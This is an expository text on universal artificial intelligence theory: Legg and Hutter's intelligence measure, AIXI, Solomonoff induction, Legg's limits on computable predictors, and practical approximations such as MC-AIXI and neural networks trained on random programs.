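*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the common criticism that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. But while each extra bit halves an environment's weight, it also allows up to twice as many programs, so the total weight at each length may fall quite slowly.

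Hernández-Orallo gives a formula for a simple case, in which programs are strings of fixed-length characters and one character marks the end. If every program describes a different environment and the characters are four bits long, programs of up to 100 bits together have about 80% of the total weight. With twelve-bit characters, those programs have only about 0.2%. So the criticism is right about any single complex environment, but the combined weight of complex environments depends on how the reference machine encodes its programs.

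### Ranking some simple agents

To show that the formula gives sensible results, Legg and Hutter rank a handful of agents, beginning with one that acts at random. They expect it to have the lowest score of any agent that isn't trying to do badly. Its value will be high in some environments, because they give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it cannot take advantage of even the simplest pattern.

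Deep Blue has a very high value in the chess environment. But chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others, so its total is very low. Legg and Hutter don't say whether it would beat the random agent.

Legg later noticed that an agent able to learn only to predict endless 0s or endless 1s would score higher than Deep Blue, because the environments it can handle have very short programs. He admitted that this was counterintuitive, but said such cases arise only with artificial systems, since any person who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of zeros. He also concluded that, by this measure, AI research had gone backwards when it turned from simple general systems to specialised ones.

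Legg and Hutter place a simple *table learner* above both Deep Blue and the random agent. It keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest estimated next reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It has no special skill, but it can learn basic patterns in many environments.

**The alternating game.** The table learner cannot take its own previous action into account. To show why this matters, Legg and Hutter describe a game with two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. At step *k* the agent gets 2⁻ᵏ if its action differs from the one before, and otherwise gets nothing. The best strategy is simply to alternate. An agent can learn this if its table also covers the step before, and Legg and Hutter rank this *two-step learner* above the table learner. (Their version also records recent rewards.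 Since the rewards keep shrinking, it would never see the same rewarded history twice, so the example works only if the agent ignores them.)

The table learner does worse here than an agent that acts at random. The first time it switches, it gets a reward, credits the action it has just taken, and then keeps repeating that action without further reward. If it starts with no preference and breaks ties at random, it collects about 36% of the available reward, while the random agent gets 50%. The random agent doesn't necessarily score higher overall, because the table learner does better in other simple games. But this example, which is Legg and Hutter's own, is an exception to their claim that the table learner does better in almost all environments.

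An agent needs more than memory when it has to give up a reward now to get a larger one later. In the playground slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a slide and can rest or climb. Resting at step *k* earns a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing earns nothing, but at the next step the agent slides back down, whatever it does, and gets 2⁻ᵏ for that step. At step 1, the agent can therefore rest for 1/32 or climb and get 1/4 at step 2. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that always climbs collects 1/3.

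The table learner and the two-step learner look only at the next reward, so Legg and Hutter expect them to stay at the bottom except when they climb by chance. Their last simple agent, the *two-step planner*, has the same memory as the two-step learner but usually chooses the action with the highest estimated total over the next two rewards. It can therefore tell that climbing is worthwhile, and Legg and Hutter rank it above the others. Acting at random also does fairly well here, earning 0.225, more than three times as much as always resting.

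### How firm the ranking is

Only the top position, held by Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, has a proof. Legg and Hutter say this is easy to prove, and it follows almost directly from how they define AIXI and the measure. They argue for the other rankings informally, with phrases such as "in general" and "as we would intuitively expect". They also admit that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish which scores higher.

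The weakest step in the argument is from greater flexibility to a higher score. Legg and Hutter reason that the two-step learner can adapt to any pattern the table learner can, so its value should generally be higher. But a bigger table takes longer to fill. With two actions and ten possible observations, the table learner has 20 entries to estimate, while a table covering the last two observations and the last two actions has 400. If an environment gives most of its reward early, the simpler agent may collect more of it while the two-step learner is still learning. The ranking is plausible because many of the simplest environments have few observations or none, but a proof would have to show that the gains outweigh the losses across all of E.

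In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness state the claim more strongly than the original argument supports, saying that "it can be shown" that the measure sensibly orders simple adaptive agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* is sceptical that anyone will prove interesting general properties of the measure, because such properties would either depend on arbitrary details of the definition or be too weak to matter. Any proof of the ranking would also have to specify the reference machine, because Leike and Hutter showed that, in a version with discounting, any computable agent can score close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

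Legg and Hutter say it is difficult to know where a person would rank without experiments. People should do well in extremely simple environments, where they can spot the pattern and use it. Their performance in more complex environments is hard to predict, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and most computable environments produce nothing like it. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

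## AIXI, the agent that would score highest

AIXI ranks first on Legg and Hutter's measure because Hutter designed it to maximize expected reward in an environment it doesn't know. It predicts using a method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s and plans using standard decision theory.

### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff considered a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one bit at a time from an unknown process. The task is to work out how likely the next bit is to be a 1.

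Legg leads up to Solomonoff's answer with the example of a coin that may have two heads, two tails or one of each. Each possibility starts with a weight of one third. The coin then comes up heads four times in a row, which rules out two tails. A two-headed coin always does this, while a normal coin does it one time in 16, so the weights become 16/17 for the two-headed coin and 1/17 for the normal one. Averaging their predictions with these weights gives a 33/34 chance that the next toss will also be heads.

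Statisticians call this way of updating the weights Bayes' rule. It works for any list of explanations, but someone has to choose the list and the starting weights. Solomonoff induction uses a list of every program, runs them all on the reference machine and discards those whose output doesn't begin with the bits seen so far. Each remaining program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print a 1 next. After 1111, for example, a program that prints 1s forever has far more weight than one that prints four 1s and then the digits of π.

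Legg also describes a version that uses computable rules for assigning probabilities, so that "a fair coin" can be a candidate as well as a fixed sequence. Each rule ν has the simplicity weight 2^(−K(ν)), and the probability that the sequence begins with the bits x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), added up over every rule ν

The two versions never differ by more than a constant factor.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that these predictions quickly become accurate. Let μ be the true rule, μₜ the true probability that bit *t* is a 0, given the bits before it, and ξₜ the predicted probability. Then

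Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), added up over every step t

where E stands for the expected value. The left side adds up the errors over an infinite sequence, and the right side is a fixed number. If the true rule takes 100 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so one should expect no more than about 3,500 such predictions, however long the sequence goes on.

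The proof assumes that the true rule, μ, is one of the candidates. Its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so ξ gives every sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. On average, each bad prediction lowers ξ's probability for the actual sequence relative to μ's. The total drop can never exceed a factor of 2^K(μ), which limits how much error can build up.

The theorem requires the true rule to be computable and covers only sequences that the predictor cannot influence. Legg's examples are the movement of the planets and the stock market, if the investor isn't rich enough to move prices. A chess player's moves affect what happens next, so prediction alone isn't enough.

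### From prediction to action

Hutter began with an agent that already knows its environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, this agent plans by considering every sequence of actions and responses up to some final step, averaging over what the environment might do, and picking the best action at each point. It has to add up all the future rewards, because an agent that looked just one reward ahead would play terribly in a series of chess games where only winning is rewarded.

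He then replaced the known environment with Solomonoff's mixture of all computable ones, extended to environments that respond to actions. The result is AIXI, which chooses its action at step *k* by this equation:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each symbol show what it ranges over, and *m* is the last step the agent plans for. In this version the agent acts first, and an observation and reward follow each action.

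The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program *q* that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards received so far, followed by one possible future up to step *m*. Each program adds 2^(−ℓ(q)) to the weight of that future. The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect in that future.

Further left, each Σ averages over what the environment might send, and each max picks the action with the highest average. The two alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. AIXI works back from step *m* to the present, where the arg max picks the action with the highest expected total reward. After taking that action and receiving the next observation and reward, AIXI repeats the calculation.

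The programs in the equation are deterministic, but games of chance are still included because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, as Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He also wrote there that a program could at least approach AIXI's choices by revising its answer indefinitely. Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that in general this is possible only for a version that only has to choose a nearly optimal action.

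### A small decision

Suppose an agent has to pull one of two levers, and only two environments are possible. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in both. The right lever gives 0 in the simpler environment, which has a 10-bit program, and 1 in the more complex one, which has a 13-bit program. Because its program is three bits shorter, the simpler environment gets eight times the weight. The right lever's weighted average reward is therefore 1/9, so AIXI would pull the left one.

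Now suppose a lamp flashes a few times before the pull. In the simpler environment, each flash is equally likely to be red or green, while in the complex one it is always green. Each green flash halves the simpler environment's weight relative to the complex one's.

| Green flashes | Simpler environment's share | Complex environment's share | Right lever is worth | Left lever is worth | AIXI pulls |
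|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | left |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | left |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | left |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | either |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.5 | right |

A single red flash would rule out the complex environment, and AIXI would pull left however many green flashes it had seen.

The lever example also shows how AIXI decides whether to experiment. Suppose there is no lamp and the agent has ten pulls. Always pulling left earns 5. Pulling right once reveals which environment the agent is in. There is a 1/9 chance that it can keep pulling right and earn 10, and an 8/9 chance that the first pull earns nothing and it earns 4.5 by pulling left for the other nine. The average is 5.11, so AIXI tries the right lever. With eight pulls the two plans are equally good, and with fewer than eight AIXI would never try the right lever.

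AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploring. It explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and it stops once it is sure enough about its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, contrasts this with methods that reward an agent for novelty.

### The agent and the measure

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in the mixed environment ξ, so Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest expected reward in ξ, so it has the highest Υ. The thesis describes AIXI with discounted rewards, so Legg first has to replace the discounting with the cap on total reward.

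Hutter's "intelligence order relation" rests on the same idea. It ranks one agent at or above another if the first can expect at least as much reward in the mixture. AIXI ranks highest because Hutter built the relation around it. Legg thought that anyone calling this a ranking of *intelligence* would need to show how it related to what people mean by the word, so he began with psychologists' definitions. He calls his own measure "in some sense the dual" of AIXI.

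Legg points out that the highest possible Υ is an upper bound on the intelligence of all future machines, however powerful their hardware and algorithms. This bound is below 1 because some computable environments never give reward. Leike and Hutter observe that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that plans as carefully as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as possible, gets the lowest score.

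If rewards are capped but not discounted, a best agent need not exist, even for a single simple environment. Suppose an environment rewards the agent only once, when it first presses a button, and the reward at step *k* is 1 − 1/k. The total stays below 1, but waiting another step always gives a larger reward, so there is no best time to press. Scores on the mixture still have a least upper bound, and agents can get arbitrarily close to it, but showing that any agent reaches it would take a further argument.

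The bound is not independent evidence that Υ captures intelligence. The proof works for any set of weights, so it cannot show that the simplicity weights are the right ones. If environments that resembled chess had the most weight, for example, an agent that planned for the most reward in that mixture would score highest. A proof that AIXI does well by some standard other than the average it is defined to maximize would be better evidence.

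Hutter had proved one such result, that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another agent ever chooses differently from the foolish one, there is an environment that gives reward forever after the foolish choice and none otherwise. The other agent does worse there, so it can't match the foolish agent everywhere.

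### Environments where mistakes can be undone

In his third chapter, Legg uses a more demanding standard that still gives the agent time to learn. An agent is *self-optimising* in an environment if, over time, its expected future reward converges to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

No agent can achieve this everywhere. In Hutter's Heaven and Hell example, an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward for ever and the other to none, and the agent cannot go back. An agent that knows the environment picks the right door, but any other agent has to guess. Whichever door it picks will be wrong either in this environment or in the one with the doors swapped.

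Hutter proved that if *any* agent is self-optimising throughout a class of environments, then the universal agent for that class is too. This universal agent is AIXI with all candidate environments outside the class removed. The remaining question was which classes have a self-optimising agent. Hutter had an answer for certain Markov decision processes and expected it to extend to related classes, and Legg set out to supply the details Hutter had left open.

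A *Markov decision process* is an environment in which the next observation and reward depend only on the last observation and the agent's latest action. Legg calls one *ergodic* if some agent could act so that every observation can eventually lead to every other, without observations recurring in a fixed cycle. An environment that strictly alternates between two observations fails this test because each one returns exactly every two steps. In an ergodic environment, no action has permanent consequences, so an agent can recover from its mistakes and learn from them.

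Legg classified environments by how much of the history affects what comes next:

| Class | What the next observation and reward depend on | Example | Is some agent self-optimising throughout the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli scheme | nothing earlier | repeated throws of a die, with a reward for each six | yes |
| Bandit | the latest action | a machine with several levers that pay out at different rates | yes |
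| Classification problem | the last case shown and the agent's answer | diagnosing patients from medical measurements | yes |
| Repeated strategic game | the current match | playing chess again and again | yes |
| Ergodic Markov decision process | the last observation and latest action | choosing which way to move a counter round a ring of 20 cells | yes |
| Any Markov decision process | the last observation and latest action | Heaven and Hell | no |
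| Partially observable Markov decision process | a state the agent can't reliably see | the same ring, with the true signal coming through only 61% of the time | no |

Bernoulli schemes, bandits and classification problems are all special cases of ergodic Markov decision processes, but repeated games are not, because some positions can occur only at certain points in a match. Legg addresses this by treating all of the agent's moves in a match as a single action, which turns the game into a bandit. As he writes it, the agent would have to commit to every move before seeing the opponent's replies. Making each action a complete strategy for the match would fix the argument, since there are only finitely many such strategies.

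These results are evidence that doesn't depend on AIXI's average score, and Legg says the diversity of the classes adds weight to the claim that AIXI is superintelligent. But they concern universal agents that consider only environments from the right class, such as ergodic ones. The agent for ergodic environments also needs a horizon that grows without limit. AIXI considers every computable environment, including those with doors that lock behind it. Leike and Hutter showed that with an unlucky choice of reference machine, it can get stuck pulling any lever that gives some reward.

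The results also don't show how fast the agent learns. Legg gives the example of an environment with many buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With about a million buttons, it takes only 20 bits to specify the right one. Solomonoff's theorem would limit the total error in predicting a sequence whose rule takes 20 bits to about 7. But an agent that has to find the button by trial and error will on average press about half a million wrong ones first, and no general agent can do better. Legg calls the lack of results about speed a significant weakness in the theory.

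### Traps, and when AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform well in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI might not, and neither might any other agent of this kind, whatever starting weights it uses.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that Orseau's proof works because AIXI eventually stops exploring. They also distinguish two standards of optimality. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment of a class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. Hutter's conjecture concerned the weak standard.

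Lattimore and Hutter show that no agent can meet the strong standard in every computable environment if it discounts future rewards in a computable way. Suppose going up always pays ½ and going down pays nothing. An agent that approaches the best possible result must eventually stop making long runs of downs. A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent sees exactly what it would have seen in the first environment, so it never makes that run and keeps collecting ½ forever.

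AIXI is therefore no worse than any other agent by the strong standard. It is worse by the weak standard under some kinds of discounting, including the usual fixed rate, because another (uncomputable) agent can meet that standard. Lattimore and Hutter construct such an agent. It works much like AIXI but sometimes explores, often and deeply enough to find hidden rewards but rarely enough to use what it learns. With other kinds of discounting, no agent can meet even the weak standard.

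It isn't clear that meeting this standard is desirable, though. Both standards compare an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would earn more. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp, which Lattimore designed to meet the weak standard, has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

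Orseau's result refutes the claim that AIXI eventually masters every environment where some agent could. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AIXI acts sensibly on what it knows, because with only a few pulls left, it is reasonable not to try an unpromising lever. But this defence depends on the starting weights being reasonable, and AIXI may never correct them if they are not. Solomonoff induction receives the next bit of the sequence whatever it predicted, whereas AIXI sees the results of the actions it takes but may not learn what other actions would have led to, so a mistaken belief that an action is dangerous can last forever.

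### Where the theory stands

The fullest recent treatment is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Genewein and colleagues recommend it for open problems and recent developments.

They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model, not with the finished model. A fairer test of a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data. A more specialised method might still do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell an engineer how to build a modern engine, and they doubt that the theory is the main force behind current progress in AI.

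Researchers have found ways to deal with AIXI's lack of exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one candidate environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one, so even unlikely candidates are tried occasionally. In the two-lever example, the agent would sometimes try the right lever even with too few pulls left to make this worthwhile on average.

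*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises the agent's goal by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function, which can assign a value to any history, including one that ends early. The proof that a best agent exists requires this function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the value only slightly. The button that gives more reward the longer the agent waits breaks this condition, because the reward is still close to 1 however late it comes.

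## What computable learners cannot do

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI. In the 2006 paper that became chapter 5 of his thesis, Legg proved that no computable method can be almost as general and just as elegant. Some researchers have hoped to find such a method by using Solomonoff induction and AIXI as guides. Legg's proofs are surprisingly short and are his most original mathematics.

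Legg made the task as easy as he could for the predictor, a program that reads any finite string of bits and eventually guesses the next bit. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It counts as learning a sequence if at some point it stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell which mistake was the last. The sequences must all be computable, since no program could learn the others.

### A sequence for every predictor

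One simple predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can build a sequence that it always gets wrong by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its guess.

| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The result is 101010…, a simple pattern, yet the majority rule gets every bit wrong. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit would learn this sequence at once. But if its first guess is 1, the same construction produces an endless string of 0s, and the predictor gets every bit of that wrong.

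The construction works for any computable predictor. The resulting sequence is no more complex than the predictor, apart from a small constant, because the program that generates it is just the predictor plus a loop that flips each guess. Using probabilities doesn't help, because the next bit can always be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

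The basic argument is older than Legg's paper. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal method of inductive reasoning. Legg cites a similar observation from 1985 by the statistician Philip Dawid. Legg's own contribution was to ask how complex the sequences and the predictors have to be.

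### General predictors have to be complex

Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. There is some sequence that it always gets wrong, and this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, or the predictor would have learned it. But the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about *n*.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about *n* bits is enough. His predictor has a built-in number, *h*, which is the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce output for ever. After seeing *k* bits, it runs all the programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have each produced *k* + 1 bits. It then discards those that don't match the data and predicts the next bit from the first one left. Without *h*, it could not tell whether a program that had stopped producing output would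 ever produce more. Storing *h* takes about *n* bits, plus roughly 20 more when *n* is 1,000.

The limit applies to learning every sequence up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence that repeats the same billion random bits forever has a complexity of about a billion bits, but a short program that looks for repeating blocks will learn it.

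Legg therefore proposed measuring a sequence by the shortest program that can *learn* it, rather than the shortest that can generate it. The repeating block scores very low on this measure. To show that some sequences score high, he imagined a predictor that always follows whichever predictor shorter than *n* bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. In the sequence that defeats this combined predictor, the short predictor with the fewest mistakes is wrong at every step. Every short predictor therefore makes infinitely many mistakes, and none can learn the sequence.

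### Powerful predictors that nobody can identify

Legg's next theorem concerns what can be proved about powerful predictors. Given a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, one can write a program that goes through all its proofs in turn. The program stops when it finds a proof that a specific predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, and it prints that predictor.

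This search program is short. It needs the axioms, a loop and the number *n*, which takes only about log *n* bits to write down. So anything it prints has low complexity. But a predictor with this ability has a complexity of at least about *n*, so once *n* is large enough, the search can never succeed. Powerful predictors exist, but the system cannot prove of any particular one that it is powerful. (Legg asks only that the system be consistent. His argument seems to need slightly more, namely that whatever the system proves about predictors is true.)

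For example, someone could write a version of the predictor with the built-in number for every possible value of *h* and be certain that one of them works, but beyond some *n* they could not prove which one.

Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, although he gives no calculation. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about a line or two of text, so the limit affects short programs as well as very large ones.

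### The slow way out

The sequences that no simple predictor can learn take extremely long to compute. Legg proved that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program can produce the first *n* bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*.

After seeing *n* bits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps those that reproduce the data and output at least one more bit, then copies the next bit from the first of them in a fixed order. Only finitely many programs come before the right one in that order, and each of them either turns out to be wrong or gives the same predictions. Once the wrong ones have been ruled out, the predictor makes no more mistakes.

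The predictor is far too slow to be practical. After 100 bits it would need up to 2²⁰² steps, or about 6 followed by 60 zeros. Its slowness is also why it doesn't contradict the earlier theorem. There is still a sequence that it always gets wrong, but generating that sequence means running the predictor at every step, which takes far longer than the time limit of 2ⁿ allows. Legg notes that a much faster-growing limit would also work.

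### Does progress have to be experimental?

Legg concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist". He called a theory constructive if one could turn it into a program. Complex theories are hard to analyse, and beyond some level of complexity impossible to analyse, so he expected the development of very general predictors to become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extended this to agents, because an agent has to predict its rewards. The extension holds in the worst case, because an environment can reward the agent for guessing the next bit of a sequence. Each of the defeating sequences then becomes an environment in which the agent earns nothing.

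The conclusion about experiments is weaker than the theorems. The theorems concern predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences that nobody could generate. For the other sequences, the slow predictor is already an elegant and computable theory, but it lacks speed. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, as long as flipping a bit adds little to the measured complexity, so a very general predictor has to be long or slow or both. But this doesn't establish how long or slow a predictor has to be for the sequences people care about.

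A short learning program can also produce a very complex predictor by training on a large amount of data, with the complexity coming from the data. Legg's theorems don't rule out an elegant theory of how to do that, or proofs of more modest guarantees, such as that a method learns every sequence in which the next bit depends on the last few.

Legg seems to have accepted much of this. He suggested restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and studying how quickly a predictor learns, but warned that the analysis would be much harder. In the last chapter of his thesis, he even thought a breakthrough might come if someone discovered an elegant and powerful algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequence.

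### A learning rule from AIXI

Chapter 6 of the thesis began as an attempt to scale AIXI down. Hutter's earlier version, AIXI*tl*, was computable because it limited program length and running time, but it still needed impossibly large resources. Jan Poland and Hutter had also produced a usable program, but it could play only games with two choices for each player, looking eight rounds ahead.

Legg and Hutter started from one part of AIXI's problem, estimating how much reward will follow from each situation, or *state*. The usual method is temporal difference learning. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it adjusts its estimate V(*s*):

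V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The brackets contain the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before, with future rewards discounted by γ. The learning rate, α, which someone has to tune by hand, determines how far the estimate moves. If it is too high, the estimates never settle, and if it is too low, learning takes too long.

Hutter and Legg (2008), in *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate*, replaced α with a formula. They looked for the estimates that would minimise the squared error against the rewards that actually followed, and the calculation gave a separate learning rate for each move:

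β = [N(s′) / N(s)] · 1 / [N(s′) − γE(s′)]

N counts the visits to a state, and E is a similar count that fades more quickly. If the agent has seen *s′* ten times as often as *s*, the first factor is 10, so the poorly known estimate moves a long way towards the better known one. Legg admits in the thesis that the intuition behind the second factor wasn't clear to them. The full rule, called HL(λ), also updates states visited earlier. Its remaining parameter, λ, controls how fast old evidence fades and can be set to 1 in an unchanging environment.

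Legg tested the rule on a chain of 21 states, in which a counter moves up or down at random, with a reward of 1 at one end and −1 at the other. HL(λ) learned faster than the standard method and ended with more accurate estimates. On a chain of 51 states, the standard method came close to HL(λ) only after he tried several formulas for lowering its learning rate over time. He also built the rule into Sarsa(λ), a standard method for choosing actions, and tested it on a small grid where a wind pushes the agent off course. This version performed much better than ordinary Sarsa(λ), although each step took 1.7 times as long.

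These are good results on very small problems. The rule keeps a separate entry for every state, so it couldn't have handled inputs such as camera images, and Legg had no proof that its estimates converge. He also says the equations no longer look much like AIXI.

### AIXI on a workstation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) stayed much closer to AIXI. It kept the division into prediction and planning but replaced each part with something a computer could run. The team included Hutter and David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind.

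To make predictions, their agent averages over a smaller set of candidates instead of all programs. In each candidate, the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits, at most 96 in these experiments, and simpler candidates get more weight. There are too many candidates to check one by one, but a technique called context tree weighting calculates the exact average quickly.

To plan, AIXI would consider every possible future. One of the test games has 4 actions and 16 observations, so looking 8 steps ahead gives up to 64⁸ futures, or about 280 trillion, even without counting differences in reward. The agent instead uses its own predictions to simulate a few hundred futures, and spends more of them on actions that look promising. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, was already popular in Go programs.

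The agent started each game without knowing the rules. With enough experience and planning, it came close to the best possible play in eight games:

| Game | What makes it hard | Steps of experience | Imagined futures per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 4 cells | every cell looks the same | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | some cells look alike | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
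| Tiger | listening reveals the right door only 85% of the time | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended tiger | the agent must listen sitting down, then stand up | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | every cell looks the same | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | many positions, against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | the opponent has a slight bias | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
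| Kuhn poker | a three-card game with bluffing | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

It matched or beat two rival general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where they could be compared. The ninth test was a version of Pacman in which the agent senses only the walls around it, whatever is in its line of sight, and a faint smell of food. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

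The agent showed that the theory of AIXI could lead to a working program, but the team had to give up a lot of generality to build it. For example, a very short program can generate the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and so on, in which each run of 0s is one longer than the last. Once the runs are longer than 96 bits, a predictor with a 96-bit memory can't predict when the next 1 is due. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to make it try random actions because, unlike AIXI, it couldn't plan far enough ahead to account for the value of exploring. Legg and Veness later ran both this agent and a version of HL(λ) on AIQ, their computable test of intelligence.

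### Networks trained on random programs

A newer approach trains a neural network to imitate Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tried this in the Google DeepMind paper *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a tiny language, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The networks aren't given the programs, so to predict well on average they have to weigh the possible programs, as Solomonoff induction does. A perfect network with unlimited training would match Solomonoff induction, except for the limits on the programs, which could run for only 1,000 steps and print at most 256 symbols.

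Larger networks did better. Context tree weighting is known to be the best possible predictor for a simpler kind of data, and the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched it on that data. Transformers trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks they hadn't trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the Transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff induction is.

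By Legg's theorem, a trained network can't be a universal predictor, because it is computable. But if the programs that generate the training data have limited running time, a simple, slow predictor could learn that data, and the network may be learning a fast approximation to that predictor.

Li and Teng (2026) showed in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor whose average loss is within η bits of the ideal can still have a total squared error that grows in proportion to η · 2ᴷ in a given environment of complexity K. With η at 0.001 and K at 30, that is about a million, whereas the ideal predictor's total error would be at most about 20. This is possible because a predictor can fail completely after a very rare opening sequence with almost no change in its average loss. But averaged over all environments, with simple ones counting most, the extra error is only about η.

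If a computable predictor always stayed within a fixed η of the ideal, Li and Teng's bound would make its total error finite in every computable environment. But Legg's construction gives an environment where the error is infinite, so no computable predictor can stay that close, and the gap must keep growing as the sequences get longer. The gap can still be small over sequences of a fixed length. Universal intelligence is a similarly weighted average, so Legg's worst-case theorems don't by themselves mean that computable agents must score badly on it.

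### What language models show

Language models can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that this could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a similar case and cite evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. They also change the ideal by giving Solomonoff induction access to everything the learner already knows, such as the contents of the internet. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this version only if its code contains further information about the data.

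*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) points out that computable functions can approximate Solomonoff's weights more and more closely. Sterkenburg explains that this helps less than it seems to, because a prediction is a ratio of two such weights, and approximations to the ratio can get worse before they get better. To make a prediction, one has to stop approximating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is another computable predictor, and some sequence defeats it too.

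*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a more direct objection. It argues that learning succeeds because of structure in the training data. In the DeepMind experiment, for instance, a program generator supplied that structure, and more computation on the same data would not by itself change what the network was learning to predict. The paper seems right about where the structure comes from, but that doesn't settle how well the trained network approximates Solomonoff induction on the sequences it is given.

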